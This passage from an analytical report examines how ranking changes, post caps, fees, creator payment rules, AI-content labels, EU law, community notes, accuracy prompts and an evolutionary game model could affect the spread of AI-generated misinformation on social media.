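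Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of Burton's co-authors, warns in *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) that a better ranking achieves little if it makes users leave. Burton thinks regulation may be necessary if platforms see the alternatives as a threat to their business.

Li and Gao are more hopeful about their gate. In their simulation, expected engagement per view rose by 37% at a threshold of 2. But the simulator shows every post in proportion to its score, so a rule that moves views from weak posts to strong ones will raise that figure. Real feeds already concentrate views on the strongest posts, so they would probably gain much less.

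None of these studies gave producers much chance to adapt. Burton and colleagues used a fixed set of posts, as did Li and Gao. In the field trials, only the participants saw a different feed, so producers had almost the same reach as before and nothing new to learn from. On Bluesky, the engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted. Six months was probably long enough for users to get used to a new ranking, as Stray and colleagues argue, but producers would start adapting only once a platform applied it to everyone.

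Stray and colleagues expect that producers would then make more constructive posts. The simulation by Gao and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since repeated rewriting for a fixed ranker weakened the link between rank and quality. Much depends on how easily producers can supply the rewarded trait without improving anything else. A producer can generate a constructive tone with almost no effort, making a post sound kinder and more balanced without changing the false claim in it.

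## Which changes to production, labelling and sharing would alter what spreads?

Producers can adapt to any score, so changing the ranking alone may achieve little. Platforms and governments can also change how much producers post, what they earn, what viewers learn about a post's origin and how readily people share it. In the Price equation, most of these measures change w, the number of imitations a post leads to. A label can also change z, because a generated picture no longer deceives people about its origin once they know it was generated.

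### Caps, fees and identity checks

In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), 43 online safety experts said generative AI greatly increases the scale and speed of attacks. It also weakens a common defence, in which platforms store digital fingerprints of known terrorist or child-abuse images and use them to recognise copies. One shared database of extremist material held 2.3 million fingerprints of 408,000 distinct items in early 2024. Fingerprinting works when people repost the same file, but a generator can make a new picture for every post.

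A cap on posts limits the number of variants, whatever they contain. In the earlier example, 200 generated posts raised a feed's deceptive share from 10% to 37%. If a cap had allowed only 20 of them, the share would have risen to 17%.

But a cap can also strengthen selection, because each remaining variant gets a larger trial audience. In the earlier table of noisy trials, cutting the number of variants from 10,000 to 1,000 roughly doubled the winner's appeal and its expected deceptiveness. Selection was strongest at about 300 variants, so tightening the cap would weaken selection only below that number.

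The result changes if the platform can predict a post's appeal before anyone sees it. With the fairly weak predictions in the earlier example, a cap of 1,000 lowers the winner's expected appeal from about 3.1 to 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, because the platform was already giving its trial views to the most promising variants. A cap is most likely to backfire on a platform that can barely predict the appeal of new posts before testing them, if deceptive posts draw more engagement than accurate ones.

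A limit of 20 posts a day per account would restrict many of the "impression zombies" on X, but their owners could easily evade it by opening more accounts. Identity checks would let a platform apply the limit to each person rather than each account, and would make it harder for someone it had stopped paying to return under another name. But the checks would also burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and a producer could still rent other people's verified accounts.

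A fee is harder to evade if the platform charges it per post. A fee of $1 per video would raise the break-even point of the earlier 10-cent generated video from 4,000 views to 44,000, but would raise that of the $100 video by only 1%. A fee of $1 a year per account would do almost nothing, since an account that posts twenty times a day would pay about a hundredth of a cent per post. The main drawback of a fee per post is that people who post for friends and earn nothing would pay it too.

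### Creator payments

A platform can also stop paying for content it doesn't want. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined the policies of 40 platforms in the spring of 2025. About two thirds had explicit rules on AI content, and one of the six main kinds of rule limited earning money from it.

The best-known payment rules target repetition and copying. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that mass-produced or repetitive videos, which it now calls "inauthentic content", cannot earn advertising money. It did not exclude videos merely for using AI. That month Meta announced that Facebook accounts that repeatedly reused other people's material would temporarily lose payments, and that all their posts would be shown to fewer people. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays for original videos longer than a minute.

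Such rules fit the finding that successful AI accounts often post slight variations on one format. However, these accounts can use a generator to make their videos differ more with little effort, and an original video can still be false. When Science Feedback ran its audit, after YouTube's clarification, the channel with the generated doctor was still earning advertising money.

Platforms don't publish what individual accounts earn, so outsiders cannot easily measure whether these rules reduce production. Platforms would have to withhold payment very reliably to deter people who make videos for 10 cents each. If a platform refused to pay for nine out of ten of these videos, their producers would break even at an average of 40,000 views per video, still a hundredth of what the $100 video needs. Producers who earn their money elsewhere, for example by selling supplements, would lose nothing.

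Acerbi suggests comparing accounts that earn money with accounts that don't, to test whether paid producers respond more to engagement figures, as he expects. If they do, changing the payments should change what producers make.

### What AI labels do to engagement and belief

The largest study of labels and engagement, *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024), compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI-generated content. It covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that posts with a disclosure got 7 to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall than comparable posts without one.

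Creators may have been more willing to disclose AI in their weaker posts, which would exaggerate the drop in engagement. But Carney and colleagues also ran eight preregistered experiments, and disclosure reduced engagement in those too. They attributed this to a weaker "parasocial connection", the one-sided bond that viewers form with a creator, partly because viewers thought the creator had made less effort. Worries about quality and a general dislike of AI did not explain it. Disclosures that suggested more effort reduced the loss. Viewers can't check how long a video took to make, so producers could recover some engagement by exaggerating it.

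*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* reports two online experiments in which 325 and 371 participants viewed Instagram profiles labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Copenhagen Business School describes what appears to be the same research. Engagement fell when identical content carried an AI label, especially if the content was emotional. It fell substantially for content labelled as fully AI-generated and much less for content labelled as AI-enhanced.

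Other studies found no loss of engagement. Stanusch and colleagues saw no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content in TikTok's search results, and no clear relationship between a label and a post's position. Their comparison was much smaller, though, and could easily have missed a difference of 7%. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure could even raise engagement while lowering viewers' opinion of the quality. A modest loss is therefore the best estimate for TikTok, but not necessarily for every platform or format.

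Labels can also make people less likely to believe true content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites an experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi in which people trusted headlines less when they carried an AI label, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. They were also less willing to share the headlines. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

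An AI label describes how a post was made, but many viewers treat it as information about whether the post is true. A label that warns of possible harm addresses that question directly. In research reviewed by *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts, but AI labels alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts. Harm warnings, alone or combined with AI labels, were better at discouraging sharing. However, someone must judge a post before it can carry a harm warning, whereas software can sometimes detect AI origin.

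### When only honest producers label

If disclosure reduces engagement, producers who disclose lose share to those who don't. Suppose a feed has 50 honest generated posts and 50 deceptive ones, equally engaging when unlabelled, and producers imitate posts in proportion to their engagement. If all the honest producers add a label and lose 7% of their engagement, the deceptive share rises from 50% to 52% after one round of imitation and to 67% after ten.

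The penalty can also affect a producer's reputation. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Undisclosed use, meanwhile, can appear to increase engagement. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, LinkedIn authors whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 between the first and second half of their posting history gained 5.6% more engagement per post, while those whose scores fell by at least 0.1 lost 6.4%. Other changes in their habits may explain some of this, but an author deciding whether to disclose will see only the engagement figures.

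Labelling only some AI content may also make unlabelled posts more convincing. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which labelling lowered belief in true claims made with AI and raised belief in misleading AI content left unlabelled. Viewers may reasonably assume that the platform would have labelled a fake.

Automatic labels avoid the problem only if they catch deceptive posts at least as often as honest ones. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026, using search terms such as "flood" and "war" as well as terms about AI. Three of the researchers examined 500 of the posts for deepfakes, meaning generated or altered material that could pass as authentic. The deepfakes they found had a median of 160,000 views, and platforms had labelled only 33% of them. The researchers could count only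 the deepfakes they recognised, so the true share labelled may be lower.

If platforms labelled a third of the deceptive posts in the example above, and honest producers still labelled all of theirs, the deceptive share would reach 62% after ten rounds instead of 67%. It would stay at 50% only if both kinds of post were labelled equally often.

Detection works better when the generator has marked its output. In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 realistic images and videos from ten AI tools, 15 of which carried machine-readable marks. Instagram labelled 14 of the 17, TikTok 10 and X 7. YouTube, where they uploaded only the eight videos, labelled 5. Some platforms missed content from other companies' tools. Most of the marks were gone when the researchers downloaded the files again, so a labelled video copied to another platform may arrive unmarked, though marks readable by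 Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools survived.

Honest producers still have good reason to label their content. A clear label immediately removes the deception about origin for everyone who notices it, while its effect on imitation is slow and depends on a fairly small loss of engagement. But YouTube and Instagram put some labels only in a post's description, where viewers must click to find them. These labels may do little for viewers, though they probably also reduce the producer's engagement very little.

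### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, makes some labelling compulsory. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, providers, who supply generators, must add machine-readable marks to the output. Deployers, who use the generators, must tell people when content is a deepfake. They must also say when text on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

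The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, delayed the marking duty for generators that were on the market before 2 August, giving their providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. That deadline has passed, so the duty now covers old and new generators. The regulation did not delay the duty to disclose deepfakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload tests before the December deadline, so platforms may since have received more marked files.

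A code of practice sets out how companies can comply. It is voluntary, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. The Commission published it on 10 June, and it has since been formally found adequate, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods work equally well.

The duties leave gaps at the points that matter most for selection. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, an exemption that could cover a large share of social media users. An account that earns advertising money would have trouble claiming it, but someone who posts a fake flood for fun might qualify. People and companies that only pass on others' AI content don't count as deployers either, as the law firm William Fry explains, though the guidelines encourage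 them to keep any marks and labels.

Platforms come under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks to society, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so. Regulators therefore expect large platforms to use labels, but the Act doesn't make this a fixed duty. Of the four audited platforms, only X doesn't tell creators to label realistic AI content, and Instagram's requirement doesn't cover images.

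### Notes, prompts and reputations

X's crowd-written notes address a post's claim as well as the origin of its picture. X selects them by bridging, which favors notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. The notes also supply some of the AI disclosure that posts lack. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that Chrysidis and colleagues found references to AI in 11% of notes, but in the captions of only 1% of the corrected posts.

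Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not. After the note appeared, a post got about 46% fewer reposts than expected, but the reduction over the post's whole life was only about 12%. Because 12 is about a quarter of 46, this suggests that roughly three quarters of the expected reposts had already happened by the time X showed the note. If X showed notes when half the expected reposts were still to come, the same 46% drop would reduce the total by about 23%.

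Notes are hard to speed up because someone has to notice the post, write the note and wait for ratings. For AI-made images, the first two steps typically took about half a day. Many misleading posts never get a published note. If a quarter of misleading posts got one, and each lost 12% of its reposts, misleading posts as a whole would lose 3% of their reposts. That would barely reduce the 50% advantage that deceptive posts had in the first worked example.

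Notes could have a larger effect by reducing producers' income. X announced in October 2023 that posts corrected by a note would no longer earn a share of advertising revenue. Even a late note can therefore deprive a producer of income from views the post has already received, if X withholds the money before paying out.

Accuracy prompts encourage users to think about whether a headline is true before they share it, without telling them which posts are false. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) tested these prompts as advertisements on 33 million Facebook users. Among those who had recently shared misinformation, the prompts reduced the chance of sharing more in the next hour by 2.6%.

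A small change in sharing can have a larger effect on reach, because each share leads to others. In the earlier cascade model, lowering R by 2.6% cuts the false story's average reach by 13%, from 6.7 people to 5.8, but cuts the true story's by only 2.5%. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every potential sharer sees a prompt and that the effect doesn't wear off. People who share a story to show which side they are on may also care little whether it is accurate.

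Reputational rewards change what people gain by sharing. Globig, Holtz and Sharot (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation*, added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to a simulated platform. In six experiments with 951 participants, people used these buttons to distinguish true posts from false ones more than they used likes and dislikes. Participants who received this feedback also shared a higher proportion of true posts relative to false ones. On a real platform, organised groups could press "trust" on their own side's falsehoods. The buttons would also do little to stop a generated picture that everyone believes is real.

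### A game between regulators, AI firms and users

These measures may depend on each other, since a penalty for deception works better if regulators enforce it and users avoid firms that deceive them. *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models this interaction as an evolutionary game. AI firms produce accurate or false content, users adopt or ignore it, and regulators act or do nothing. A strategy spreads within a group if it does better than the group's average.

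Accurate content costs a firm C to produce. It brings in R if users adopt it, plus a reward F if regulators are active. False content costs nothing to make. The firm loses L in reputation if users adopt it and pays a fine of α × F if regulators are active. If a share y of users adopt the content and a share z of regulators act, accurate content pays more than false content by

y(R + L) + zF(1 + α) − C

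Users weigh the value of accurate content against the harm from false content, the cost of adopting it and what they lose by ignoring it. Regulators weigh the cost of enforcement against the benefits of acting and the damage from doing nothing. In this model, a mix of strategies within a group is never stable, so each group eventually settles on one. The table shows when firms settle on accurate content.

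| Users | Regulators | Firms produce accurate content if |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Do nothing | C is negative, which the model rules out |
| Ignore it | Act | F(1 + α) is greater than C |
| Adopt it | Do nothing | R + L is greater than C |
| Adopt it | Act | R + L + F(1 + α) is greater than C |

Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives alone can effectively curb misinformation. Their own conditions don't support this as a general rule, because in the third row sales and reputation are enough without regulation. Markets fail in the main simulations because Li and colleagues set C at 10 and both R and L at 3, values they chose for illustration and did not estimate from data.

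With those values and a reward of 2, the simulation ran from 64 starting points. When the fine equalled the reward (α = 1), firms always ended up producing false content, which users ignored, even though regulators were active. When the fine was ten times the reward, all three groups reached the desired outcome. According to the model's conditions, however, both outcomes are stable when α is between 1 and 4. The simulation did not test that range, in which one society could remain stuck with false content while another with the same rules stayed honest.

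For social media, the model's most important assumption is that false content earns nothing, even when users adopt it, so firms produce it only to save money. On an engagement-ranked feed, false content can earn at least as much as accurate content. If it earned 4.5 when users adopted it, 1.5 times as much as accurate content, α would have to exceed 3.25 instead of 1 for the desired outcome to be stable.
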